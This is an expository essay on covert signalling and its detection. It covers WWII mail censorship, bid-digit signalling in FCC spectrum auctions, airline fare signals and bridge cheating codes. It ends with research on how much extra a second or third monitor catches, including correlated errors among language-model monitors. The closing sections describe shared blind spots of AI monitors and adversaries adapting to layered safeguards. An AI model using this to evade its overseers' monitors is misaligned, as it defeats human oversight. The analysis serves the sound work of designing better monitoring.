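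Some messages escaped notice because the censors did not know what to look for. In January 1940 a double agent warned the FBI to watch for "lots and lots of little dots". The FBI searched for more than a year and a half before a technician noticed a tiny gleam on an envelope that a suspected German agent was carrying. It came from a microdot, a photograph the size of a full stop that reproduced a whole typed page. Kahn reports that censors found many more once they knew what microdots were.

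German agents also adapted to the chemical tests. Some split a sheet of paper into two layers, wrote in invisible ink on the inside and rejoined them, so that chemicals brushed on the outside would not reach the writing. As with Dickinson's wrong address, the Americans learned of this through a mistake. One spy used too much ink, and it soaked through.

### Letters from prison camps

Prisoners of war had little choice in how they sent messages, since their captors read and could limit their mail. John Pryor, a British naval officer whom the Germans captured at Dunkirk in 1940, wrote to his parents in Cornwall. Bulcranium's *Mathematician solves WW2 letters* (2013) quotes a letter in which he describes saving seeds and praises the previous year's harvest in the camp's vegetable garden. A message hidden in the letter reported a failed attack by the submarine HMS Undine and what had happened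 to the submarine.

Pryor and other prisoners used codes from MI9, the British intelligence branch that communicated with the camps. According to the University of Plymouth's *John Pryor Letter*, even his family could not understand the hidden messages in his letters until researchers at the university decoded them about 70 years later.

*How British Intelligence Secretly Communicated With Men Inside POW Camps In WWII*, an article on the popular-history site War History Online, gives a rare figure for messages that got through. MI9 received 413 in May 1943, and 47 of them confirmed that parcels of smuggled equipment had arrived. German monitoring therefore missed many messages, but the count excludes any that were stopped.

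Allied censors caught German prisoners using codes too. Captured submarine officers left tiny gaps in their handwriting to mark the letters of a hidden message. A censor noticed that the gaps came where a writer would not naturally pause. The messages described Allied anti-submarine tactics and faults in German submarines. Some also outlined escape plans, which the Allies foiled.

British censors had known about this kind of signal for years. ScienceBlogs' *Hidden messages in a letter, a map and a fashion drawing* (2016) reproduces parts of their 1939 training manual, including a letter from 1914 with similar gaps. The manual says one very noticeable break should have made the examiner suspicious. The hidden message told the reader to use a different code in future, so a censor who missed it would also have missed the change.

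A hidden message can be hard to find even when you know what it says. The manual includes a fashion drawing that supposedly hides a warning about enemy reinforcements, partly in Morse code. The blog's author photographed the original at high resolution and asked his readers for help, but could not find the Morse code or work out how the rest was hidden.

### Catches without a total

Kahn gives an unusually complete count of intercepted letters for Heinz Lüning, a German spy in Havana. In November 1941, a British censor in Bermuda thought the handwriting in a Spanish-language letter looked German and sent it for a routine secret-ink test, which revealed a list of ships. Examiners then watched for the same handwriting. They intercepted 43 of the 48 letters Lüning sent to Europe. Police didn't arrest him until September 1942, ten months later, partly because investigators were gathering evidence.

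The 90% figure applies to one spy whom the censors knew about for most of that time. Finding one letter made the later ones much easier to catch. A spy whose first letter nobody noticed might have got all 48 through.

Kahn reports that American censors passed about 4,600 suspicious letters to the FBI and other agencies during the war, and that 400 of them proved to be of some importance. About 10 out of 11 led to little, even after specialists had looked at them. If a million letters a day passed through the stations for all 44 months of censorship, about one in three million was important. Neither figure accounts for important letters the censors missed.

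The false alarms also took up investigators' time. Children sent each other club messages in invisible ink made from fruit juice, and examiners could not distinguish these from spies' letters, so the FBI had to investigate them and explain to parents why their sons should stop. Many soldiers used simple codes to tell their families where they were. One tried to spell out "Tunis" by changing his father's middle initial in successive letters, but he forgot to date them, so his parents read the name as "Nutsi" and searched for it in their atlas.

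Censorship also exposed private letters to people with no right to read them. In 1944 a newspaper columnist and a congressman publicly quoted the intercepted love letters of Vivien Kellems, an industrialist who had criticised the government's tax policy. The Office of Censorship had shared copies with other agencies, and a Senate inquiry did not find out who had leaked them.

Technicians tested ordinary letters at random for secret ink. If they had recorded how many they tested and how many contained secret writing, they could have estimated how much of it was passing through the mail unnoticed. Kahn does not give those numbers, and they would have covered only the inks that the tests could reveal.

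## Closing channels in auctions, air fares and bridge

Wartime censors rarely found out what a spy did after losing a channel. Authorities have also closed ways of signalling in spectrum auctions, airline pricing and bridge tournaments, but there the later bids, fares and cards are on file, so researchers can check whether the parties stopped coordinating or carried on by other means.

### A warning in the last three digits

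The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licences to use radio spectrum since 1994. It offered many licences at once and took bids in rounds. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids on any licence. After each round the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names, so companies could see what their rivals wanted and respond.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. It offered 153 registered bidders three licences, in blocks D, E and F, in each of 493 local markets. A bid could be any whole number of dollars above the minimum. Many bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so a company could use the last three digits to write the number of a market at almost no cost.

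US West and McLeod had been outbidding each other for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59 US West also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, which McLeod had held since round 24 at $287,000. McLeod had to pay $345,000 to take Waterloo back, but it bid for Rochester again in round 62. Two rounds later US West bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown, and raised its offer for Rochester to $1,059,000. McLeod took back Marshalltown and gave up on Rochester.

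The two companies didn't need to agree on a code in private, because every bidder had the list of market numbers. The FCC had it too, and noticed the practice while the auction was still running. Unlike Ruth and Tom's code, which would be useless once the clerk understood it, US West's threat worked no matter who else could read it.

Retaliation also worked without the digits. NextWave and NorthCoast were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast suddenly bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for over a hundred rounds. NextWave paid more to recover Harrisburg and let NorthCoast have Canton. NorthCoast ended many of its bids with "011" as a signature rather than as a code for a market, and GTE had similarly used digits that stood for its name on a telephone keypad in earlier auctions. A filter that checked only for market numbers would have flagged such bids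 by mistake.

Cramton and Schwartz therefore looked for the whole pattern. Their program searched 23,157 bids for cases in which a company lost a licence to a rival and then, within two rounds, bid on another of the rival's licences in which it had shown no recent interest. The program found 559 candidates after round 40. The researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 37 episodes of retaliation, including some earlier ones that used market numbers. Companies included a market number in 23 of these episodes and won the licence they wanted in 12 of them. In the 14 episodes without a market number, they won it in seven. The success rates are almost equal, which suggests that the market numbers mattered little, though the researchers had discarded some ambiguous episodes that might have changed the comparison. AT&T used a market number early on but later retaliated only without one, perhaps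 to avoid the FCC's attention.

Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the D and E blocks they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, which the FCC reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stronger, both groups paid about the same.

It is less clear that signalling caused the difference. Sprint, which did not signal, paid unusually high prices, and excluding it lowers the non-signallers' average on the D and E blocks to $3.58. Adjusting for differences between markets gives $3.06 for the signallers and $4.41 for the rest, but the six signallers may also have been better at bidding in other ways. Looking only at licences that a company won after retaliating, Cramton and Schwartz estimated that the government lost $12 million to $17 million, in an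 auction that raised over $2 billion. They suspect the real loss was larger, because companies had to retaliate only where a rival was already pushing up the price, and the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down elsewhere. They call their evidence circumstantial and make no claim about what any bidder intended.

### A menu of nine bids

The FCC responded by having bidders pick an amount from a menu instead of typing one, starting with its sixteenth auction. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes two auctions in which the menu offered nine amounts for each licence. Three free digits allow 1,000 combinations, so by the capacity formula given earlier they carry up to 10 bits. A choice among nine amounts carries up to log₂(9), or about 3.2 bits. Naming one of 493 markets takes about 9 bits, so a company would need at least three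 bids to name a market, which US West did with one.

The menu also made the remaining bits expensive to send. Changing the last three digits of a bid costs less than $1,000, but the highest amount on the menu was typically 80% to 90% above the standing bid. Honest bidders lost little, and the menu protected them from typing errors. Several had accidentally added a zero and bid ten times what they meant to.

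But bidders could still choose which licence to bid on. The 1996 auction had 1,479 licences, so each choice could carry up to 10.5 bits, slightly more than the three digits did. A company could still punish a rival by bidding on a licence the rival held.

T-Mobile appears to have done this in 2006. It had held Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117 T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. This was T-Mobile's only bid for Columbia. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and did not bid for Hawaii again.

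To retaliate like this, a company has to know who outbid it and what else that rival holds. For the 2006 auction, the FCC had decided to hide bidders' identities only if a measure of competition fell below 3. The measure came out at 3.04, so the names stayed public. In 2008 the FCC hid them until the auction ended. Some bidders objected. MetroPCS argued that small companies need to show their lenders who else is bidding, as a sign that the licences are worth the price.

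Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions under successive rules.

| | 1995–96 | 2000–01 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts a bidder could choose from | Any | 9 | 9 | 1 for most licences, 3 for some |
| Bidders' names during the auction | Public | Public | Public | Hidden |
| Bids placed | 27,763 | 19,798 | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Bids above the minimum | 48.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Bids more than 5% above the minimum | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
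| Bidders raising their own winning bid | 2.04% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.77% |

Much of the fall from 48.7% to about 1% follows directly from the rules. A bidder who could type any amount might add a few dollars for many reasons, and even a signature such as "011" would usually put a bid above the minimum. The menu ruled out such small additions. The share of bids more than 5% above the minimum is a better guide to deliberate signals, and it fell by about three-quarters. The figure for 2008 is weak evidence of bidders' behaviour, since most licences then had only one permitted amount.

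The evidence on retaliation is more useful because the rules did not forbid it. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, there were 38 episodes in 2006 and 17 in 2008. The later auction had over twice as many bids, so the rate fell from about 23 to 5 episodes per 10,000 bids. By their loosest definition, the count fell only from 317 to 275. Some of the 17 were probably coincidences, because bidders in 2008 could not easily tell whom they were hurting. If so, some of the 38 probably were too.

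Hiding the names therefore seems to have worked where the menu failed. Bajari and Yeo are cautious about this conclusion because the companies, the licences and the industry all changed between auctions, and bidders may have found subtler methods that the definitions missed. Economists have also proposed a stronger restriction, the sealed-bid auction, in which each company submits one secret offer. Idowu and colleagues cite Paul Klemperer's argument that open ascending auctions let bidders signal to each other and punish each other immediately. In a sealed-bid auction, a company cannot use its bids to warn others, and it can undercut a cartel without the other members noticing in time to respond.

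### Fares for some future date

Airlines cannot hide their prices from each other, because they have to show them to customers. In the early 1990s US airlines also shared a fare database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. The Department of Justice sued the company and eight major airlines in December 1992. They agreed in a 1994 settlement to limits on what they could communicate through the database.

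Leff's travel blog post *More on Signaling and Anti-Trust* describes a later example of the kind of signal the government wanted to stop. American Airlines published fares with stricter advance-purchase rules that applied only to future travel dates. It lost no current passengers this way, and if other airlines did not follow, it could withdraw the change before it had any effect. The Justice Department argued that American had promised in 1994 not to do this, and the airline paid $3 million to settle.

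Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while ticket sales in the affected markets declined. Miller also looked at airlines that meet on many routes, which can punish a rival's fare cut on one route by cutting fares on another, much as US West punished McLeod in Waterloo. This contact between airlines mattered less for a time and then regained its importance. Miller concludes that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion.

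Fares were thus lower while the airlines were under investigation than after they had given up the channel. The airlines may have feared the investigators more than they needed the database. They may also have found another channel, or needed none, since each could still see what the others charged. The changes in fares are consistent with all three explanations.

Later research points to one possible substitute, the calls in which airlines discuss their earnings with investors. In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden tested whether airlines used talk of "capacity discipline" on these calls to tell each other that they were willing to offer fewer seats. Capacity fell only when airlines talked this way at the same time, and the researchers argue against the explanation that each was simply telling investors its own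 plans. Nothing shows that the airlines turned to these calls because of the 1994 settlement. But if the calls carry signals, they would be harder to restrict than a database, because investors have good reasons to ask about capacity.

Companies may also keep what they learned through a channel after it closes, like the laboratory sellers who went on colluding in silence. *The Impact of Cartel Dissolution on Prices* (Turner, 2023) found that air cargo prices did not fall after the authorities detected a cartel. The members had developed a method for working out prices, which Turner suggests gave them a basis for tacit collusion afterwards.

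The European Commission tried a narrower restriction on container shipping in 2016. Idowu and colleagues report that it found shipping companies signalling price rises through public announcements. The Commission imposed no fines, but made the companies stop publishing future prices that did not bind them. A company that has to honour an announced price rise risks losing customers if its rivals do not follow, so it can no longer test their reaction safely. The remedy removes only the uncommitted statements, which helped sellers coordinate in some of the laboratory markets. Customers can still see the prices they will pay, but so can rivals, and Miller's results suggest that visible prices may be enough for companies that already understand each other to coordinate.

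### Barriers at the bridge table

Bridge is a card game between two pairs of partners. Each player sees only their own 13 cards at first, so any hint about a partner's cards is valuable. Partners may communicate through their bids and the cards they play, as long as they disclose the meanings to their opponents. The rules forbid every other method and call prearranged secret communication "the gravest possible offence".

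Organisers closed the other channels one at a time. Players used to speak their bids, so a partner could listen for a change of tone. Bidding boxes replaced speech with printed cards that players lay on the table. Screens across the table then hid partners from each other. At the 1975 world championship in Bermuda, the first to use screens, observers reported that the Italian player Gianfranco Facchini was touching the feet of his partner, Sergio Zucchelli. The World Bridge Federation reprimanded them for the foot movements but did not convict them of cheating. Organisers put barriers under the tables as well.

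Forty years later, with all these measures in place, video recordings led to accusations against several of the world's best pairs. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) lists four pairs. The European Bridge League convicted an Israeli pair, who did not appeal. A German pair confessed and said they had felt they had to cheat to compete with other cheats. A Polish pair were still waiting for a decision. The fourth pair, Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, had played for Monaco.

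The American league also punished Fantoni and Nunes, for a code that combined noises with the spacing of their bidding cards. If the league was right, the bidding boxes that replaced spoken bids had created a new channel. Players have to lay the cards down somewhere, and few people would have thought to measure the gaps. The European accusation was about the angle at which a player put down the card he led, which is also something players can't avoid choosing.

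In the auctions, the replacement signal was worse than the original. Retaliation cost companies more than the three digits, which were free, and they could no longer target it well when the FCC hid their names. In bridge, a pair that loses one channel and finds another like it is no worse off. The angle of a card takes no extra effort, and it can answer a yes-or-no question as well as a cough can. However, no one can say how many pairs switched channels, because the records show different players in 1975 and 2015, and pairs may have been using the later channels all along.

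### The angle of a card

Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, was watching videos of the 2014 European championship when she noticed that Fantoni and Nunes placed their opening leads, the first card of the play, in an unnatural way, some vertically and others horizontally. She saw the pattern in one match and worked out a possible meaning from three more. A vertical card seemed to mean that the player also held an unseen ace, king or queen in that suit.

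She sent her idea to Kit Woolsey, a professional player, without telling him which matches she had used. He checked ten matches and found that the code, with an extra rule for players who held only one card of the suit, predicted the angle of 82 of 85 leads. Nicolas Hammond, an expert for the European league, then examined all 13 matches, ignoring the extra rule.

| | High card in the suit | No high card | Total |
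|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical lead | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Horizontal lead | 3 | 62 | 65 |

If the angle were unrelated to the cards, the probability of a match this close would be about 1 in 7 × 10²⁰.

Anyone who searches long enough can find a code that fits a set of leads, so that number is not conclusive. An expert for the players showed this with his own code, in which a vertical card meant an ace and a four, or a king, or five cards without a jack, or that Nunes was leading the only card he held in the suit. The proper check is to test the code on leads that nobody used to find it. The league did this with seven matches that Mevius had not analysed and some videos from a 2013 world championship. The code predicted 78 of these 79 leads.

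Boonstra and Meester (2024), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, argue that investigators should ask a different question. Instead of asking how unlikely the leads would be if the players were innocent, they should compare how well guilt and innocence explain them. Suppose that a cheating pair follows the code on each lead with probability p, and that an innocent pair places cards horizontally with some unknown probability q that has nothing to do with the cards. If m of n leads match the code and h of them are horizontal, the likelihood ratio is

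LR = pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ / ∫₀¹ qʰ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʰ dq.

With Woolsey's 82 matches among 85 leads, 45 horizontal leads and p = 0.9, the ratio is about 4 × 10¹⁹. Boonstra and Meester report the same ratio but print 83 matches.

Multiplying the ratio by the odds of cheating before anyone looked at the leads gives the odds afterwards. This also allows for the invented codes, because each possible code gets only a share of the initial probability. Suppose one pair in 5,000 cheats, and a cheating pair is equally likely to use any of a million codes. The odds that Fantoni and Nunes used this one are then still about 8 billion to one. The calculation compares this code only with cards placed independently of the hand, so it assumes that whoever classified the angles did so accurately.

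The European league banned both men for five years, and for life as a pair. The court overturned the bans in January 2018, by a majority. It required more than a balance of probabilities but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the majority found that the evidence fell short. About 15 of the cards lay at an angle that could count as diagonal, and eight of the 112 leads in Hammond's table gave the wrong information. The majority thought a code with these ambiguities and errors would mislead the partner. A bridge expert for the players also found hands where the partner had acted against the supposed signal, and the majority found him more convincing than the league's expert. The league's statisticians accepted that they might not know the whole code.

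The objection about errors is weak. A vertical lead came with a high card 89% of the time and a horizontal one only 5% of the time. By the measures used earlier, the angle carried about 0.6 bits per lead, and a perfect code would have carried slightly under one. Partners would use a signal this reliable. The diagonal cards do not explain the result either. When Hammond counted only cards within 10 degrees of vertical or horizontal, the probability of a chance match was still about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶, though the majority rejected that calculation because it left out a third of the leads.

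The hands that did not fit the code are a better objection, because the league had accused the pair of using a particular code and said it was extremely useful. The majority wrote that its decision did not mean the players were innocent. The league kept barring them from its events, according to *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018) in the Dutch bridge magazine IMP. So an overseer can be nearly certain that two parties are signalling and still fail to prove how they do it.

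The statistical evidence had more support in a baseball case that Boonstra and Meester also analysed. In 2017 the Houston Astros filmed the signs that opposing catchers gave their pitchers, and players banged a bin to tell the batter what kind of pitch was coming. In two games against the New York Yankees, the bangs matched a simple code for 201 of 267 pitches. Boonstra and Meester calculate a likelihood ratio of 3.4 × 10³⁰. Most of that comes from their assumption that innocent bangs would accompany at most 10% of pitches, but without this limit the ratio would still be about 10⁸. The league's investigators also had 68 witnesses and tens of thousands of messages, so they did not have to rely on such figures. The case is reassuring about the statistical method because other evidence confirmed the code it identified.

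### Too many lucky guesses

Mevius could find the code because the pair apparently used it regularly. *Detecting Cheating at Bridge*, a forum discussion of a book by Hammond, summarises his argument that code-breaking fails against cheats who vary their signals. He proposes checking instead whether a pair guesses right too often.

Organisers of online bridge have few ways to stop partners colluding, because there is no table to put a barrier under and partners can telephone each other. Yan's *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge* considers such collusion very hard or impossible to prevent, and proposes looking for traces of it in the record of play. Investigators did this when online games became the only kind available to many players. Bridge Base Online describes measuring how often a player's opening lead was the best possible one given all four hands, which an honest player cannot see.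 The investigators treated this as one piece of evidence among many.

A system named EDGAR now automates such tests. The EDGAR Association (2023), which develops it, gives the example of leading from a king without other high cards to support it. The lead tends to work well if the partner has the ace or queen and can turn out badly otherwise. An honest player has to guess, so if the partner almost always has the right card when a player makes this lead, the player probably knew. The test does not depend on how the player knew, so switching from a telephone to a messaging app does not affect it.

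A simple model shows how much evidence this takes. Suppose that honest players find the right card half of the time, and that a pair does so h times in n leads. The distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

z = (h − n/2) / (√n / 2).

A pair that succeeds 60% of the time would reach z = 4 after about 400 such leads. A pair that succeeds 55% of the time would need about 1,600. Halving the advantage quadruples the evidence an investigator needs, so cautious cheats can stay hidden for years, but only by giving up most of what they could have gained. Cheats who hide their messages better do not have to give up these gains.

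EDGAR combines many such tests over hundreds or thousands of deals. The EDGAR Association's *What Does EDGAR Actually Do?* explains that the system compares how well a pair's results fit normal play with how well they fit collusion. It does not calculate a probability of cheating. When the results fit collusion much better, an analyst reviews them, and the organisation using EDGAR decides what to do.

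The developers check each test on a small group of known cheats and an equal number of pairs they believe to be honest. They then run it on thousands of pairs and investigate the ones that stand out. Their main aim is to avoid false accusations, but they give no error rate. Even if they had tested 3,000 honest pairs without a false alarm, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below about one in 1,000. The first check also relies on cheats who had already been caught, so it may be a poor guide to how well the test detects pairs who cheat differently. An analyst who knows that the system has flagged a pair may also be more inclined to find evidence of cheating.

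Error rates are clearer in chess. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a set of lecture slides, estimates that about one player in 5,000 cheats in games played in person. At that rate, a test that is right 98% of the time would flag about 100 innocent players for every cheat, so most flags would be false, as with the coded restaurant reviews. A threshold of z = 4 has a false alarm rate of about one in 30,000. A group of 30,000 players would include about six cheats and produce about one false alarm, so if the test caught every cheat, about six flags in seven would be right.

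The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) at first planned to act fairly directly on EDGAR's results. Its *2022 Summer National Board Report* (2022) compares the system to a police radar gun, with tickets and small suspensions that members could challenge in arbitration. After members raised concerns, a letter from the ACBL (2024) described EDGAR as simply a tool for flagging suspicious activity.

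Outcome tests suit bridge unusually well because the shuffle distributes the cards at random, so investigators know how often an honest guess should succeed. Competition authorities have no such benchmark for prices. Idowu and colleagues describe programs that screen public tenders and electricity markets for suspicious patterns, such as bids that are unusually close or companies that seem to take turns winning. Some of these screens still work when only a few bidders collude. But rising costs can push up every company's price at once, as a cartel would, so authorities use the screens to decide where to investigate further.

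## Do several different monitors catch more than one?

Few human censorship systems have directly tested whether different monitors catch more than one. The New York censorship station recorded its examiners' hobbies so that one examiner could help another with a puzzling letter, but Kahn does not report how often this worked. A direct test would give several kinds of monitor the same messages, including a known number of codes, and record which codes each monitor missed. The closest evidence comes from studies where people with different backgrounds labelled the same social media posts, and from studies where different language models answered the same questions.

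### Readers who know the community

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2022), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had two pairs of readers label 1,851 tweets with images from the online network of a young gang member in Chicago. One pair, a local man and an outreach worker from a violence prevention organisation, knew the community. The other pair were graduate students in social work. The students' training included a week of observing Twitter users and 100 practice tweets, while the community pair received no instructions on what counted as aggression.

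| Readers | Share of tweets they called aggressive |
|---|---|
| First student | 2.9% |
| Second student | 4.8% |
| Either student | 6.7% |
| First insider | 13.4% |
| Second insider | 20.3% |
| Either insider | 23.6% |
| Any of the four | about 25% |

The last row follows from the 19% of tweets on which the two pairs disagreed. Using both students instead of just the second added about 2 percentage points. Including the insiders as well added another 18, but starting with the insiders and then including the students added only about one.

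Hand gestures explained much of the difference. The insiders knew, for example, that "throwing down" a gang's sign shows disrespect for that gang. Neither student was more likely to call a tweet aggressive because it showed a gesture, so comparing the two students would not have revealed the difference. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-expert readers would probably not have revealed it either.

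This supports the claim that different knowledge matters more than the number of monitors, but the evidence comes from four people, and nobody established which tweets really were aggressive. The insiders may have labelled more tweets because missing a threat could get someone they knew killed. The students may have held back to avoid stereotyping young Black people. The two pairs agreed much more closely on signs of grief and drug use.

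*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) found a similar gap with the slang of children born since 2010. The study collected 100 expressions, some of which can disguise bullying. "Let him cook", for instance, can be praise or mockery. Children aged 11 to 14 recognised 92% of the potential harm. Professional moderators recognised 38%, barely more than parents, who recognised 35%. Four language models, all older than today's, recognised between 32% and 42%. Correct answers were based on the children's own usage, which favours them, and only 24 children and 12 moderators took part.

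Knowing a community can also prevent false alarms. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected judgements of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders judged whether it was toxic to the group. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, most often because outsiders saw harm where members saw none. With posts about Asians, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

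But one insider can't speak for a whole community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that dividing readers into insiders and outsiders hides disagreements within groups, for example over slurs that some members have reclaimed. Adding an insider also prevents false alarms only if the insider can overrule other readers. If one flag is enough to stop a message, outsiders' false alarms will still stop messages.

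### People and programs together

Moderation systems often combine filters, paid reviewers and reports from users, so an overseer needs to know what each part contributes. King and colleagues found that human censors contributed far more than filters on Chinese sites. OpenAI employees reported no case that the monitor had missed.

Average scores are not enough to show how much two monitors would catch together, so researchers have to compare their mistakes item by item. In Mehta and Giunchiglia's test, moderators recognised 38% of potential harm and the best model 42%. Together they would catch 42% if the model recognised everything the moderators did, and 80% if they recognised entirely different expressions. Mehta and Giunchiglia suggest that people and models may complement each other, since some models understood context better than the moderators did, but the averages are compatible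 with either extreme.

### When different language models make the same mistake

An overseer who wants AI monitors that differ might buy them from different companies. To examine how different such models are, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that two models both answered wrongly and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a collection with three wrong answers per question, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second collection, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

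After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on the first collection and 7 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first collection, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched an average model about 5 points more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two monitors differ.

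Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two monitors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 82%, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and full agreement. The full measure also uses the probability a model assigns to each answer, so two models that narrowly favour different answers do not count as disagreeing completely.

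Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the agents it watches may therefore be too lenient with them.

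Studies from 2026 found widely varying amounts of overlap between models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 within one group of models on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. In the forecasting study, Anthropic's and Google's models had correlated at 0.74. Overlap seems to depend heavily on the task, so low overlap in one kind of work doesn't guarantee low overlap in another. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excess agreement also depends on how one defines independence and which models and questions one includes.

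### What a second and third monitor add

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the value of each extra monitor. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, the models disagreed with the majority of 100 people 32.5% of the time on average. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on about one item in 25,000.

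Suppose that a wrong answer stands for a missed signal, and that a flag from any one monitor is enough to catch it. In the blind-spot formula given earlier, c is then 5.1%, and q, each monitor's miss rate on everything else, is about 28.9%. Two monitors would both miss

0.051 + 0.949 × 0.289² ≈ 13.0%

of signals, and three would all miss 7.4%.

These figures are too optimistic, because the formula allows for only one blind spot, which all the monitors share. In practice, some models share mistakes that others avoid. The mistakes of two models had an average correlation of 0.391, so two monitors would both miss about 19.1%. The figure for three can be estimated with a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of a mistake vary from item to item. With the measured error rate and correlation, it predicts that three monitors would all miss 13.5%. It also predicts that all nine would be wrong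 on 4.7% of items and right on 28.8%, close to the 5.1% and 29.0% that Kohli counted.

| Number of monitors | Missed by all, if mistakes were independent | Missed by all, with a single shared blind spot | Missed by all, with partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| 9 | 0.004% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

On the most realistic of these estimates, the second monitor catches another 13% of all signals and the third adds less than 6%. These models were classifying sentences, not looking for codes, so the percentages would be different for real monitors.

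Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. For the nine models this is 2.2, and further models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used a different task, comparing pairs of answers, and found that ten models were worth 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

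Correlations between pairs of monitors can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. The pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%, though the difference rests on only 17 problems. In further tests, all the models failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks and the same 12.7% of science questions that required a written answer. Chen also proves that groups with identical pairwise correlations can have different shared blind spots, so an overseer has to count the cases that every monitor misses.

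Even this count is unreliable against a determined sender. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that when an adversary adapts to each safeguard separately, the safeguards no longer face the same inputs, which changes what a measure of their overlap means.

### More monitors or better-informed ones

The best single model often does as well as a panel. Kohli's nine models reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and the best of them reached 71.8% alone. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026), the closest test to the overseer's problem, compared 24 AI models used as monitors. It found that better monitors agreed with each other more, mixing model families brought no detectable benefit, and no panel clearly beat the best single monitor.

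A panel can still be useful when an overseer doesn't know in advance which monitor will be best. In Kohli's tests, a model from Alibaba came first on one set of sentences and a model from Anthropic on the next. On the first set, the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member.

Majority votes also discard correct answers that only a minority of the panel gives. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined 31,900 groups drawn from 30 models. In every group, some member was right on a question that the best member got wrong, yet a majority vote beat the best member in only about 10% of groups of three. If only one monitor recognises a code, the others will outvote it, so an overseer who wants to catch the code has to act on a single flag, or at least look into it.

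Choosing monitors with different knowledge is harder than choosing monitors that disagree. Weak monitors disagree a lot because they make different mistakes, and that kind of disagreement helps little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes comparing models by how much better their raw outputs compress together than separately. Across 38 models, this predicted shared failures better than capability and similarity of meaning alone. It could help an overseer avoid choosing near-duplicates, but it can't show whether either monitor knows a particular code.

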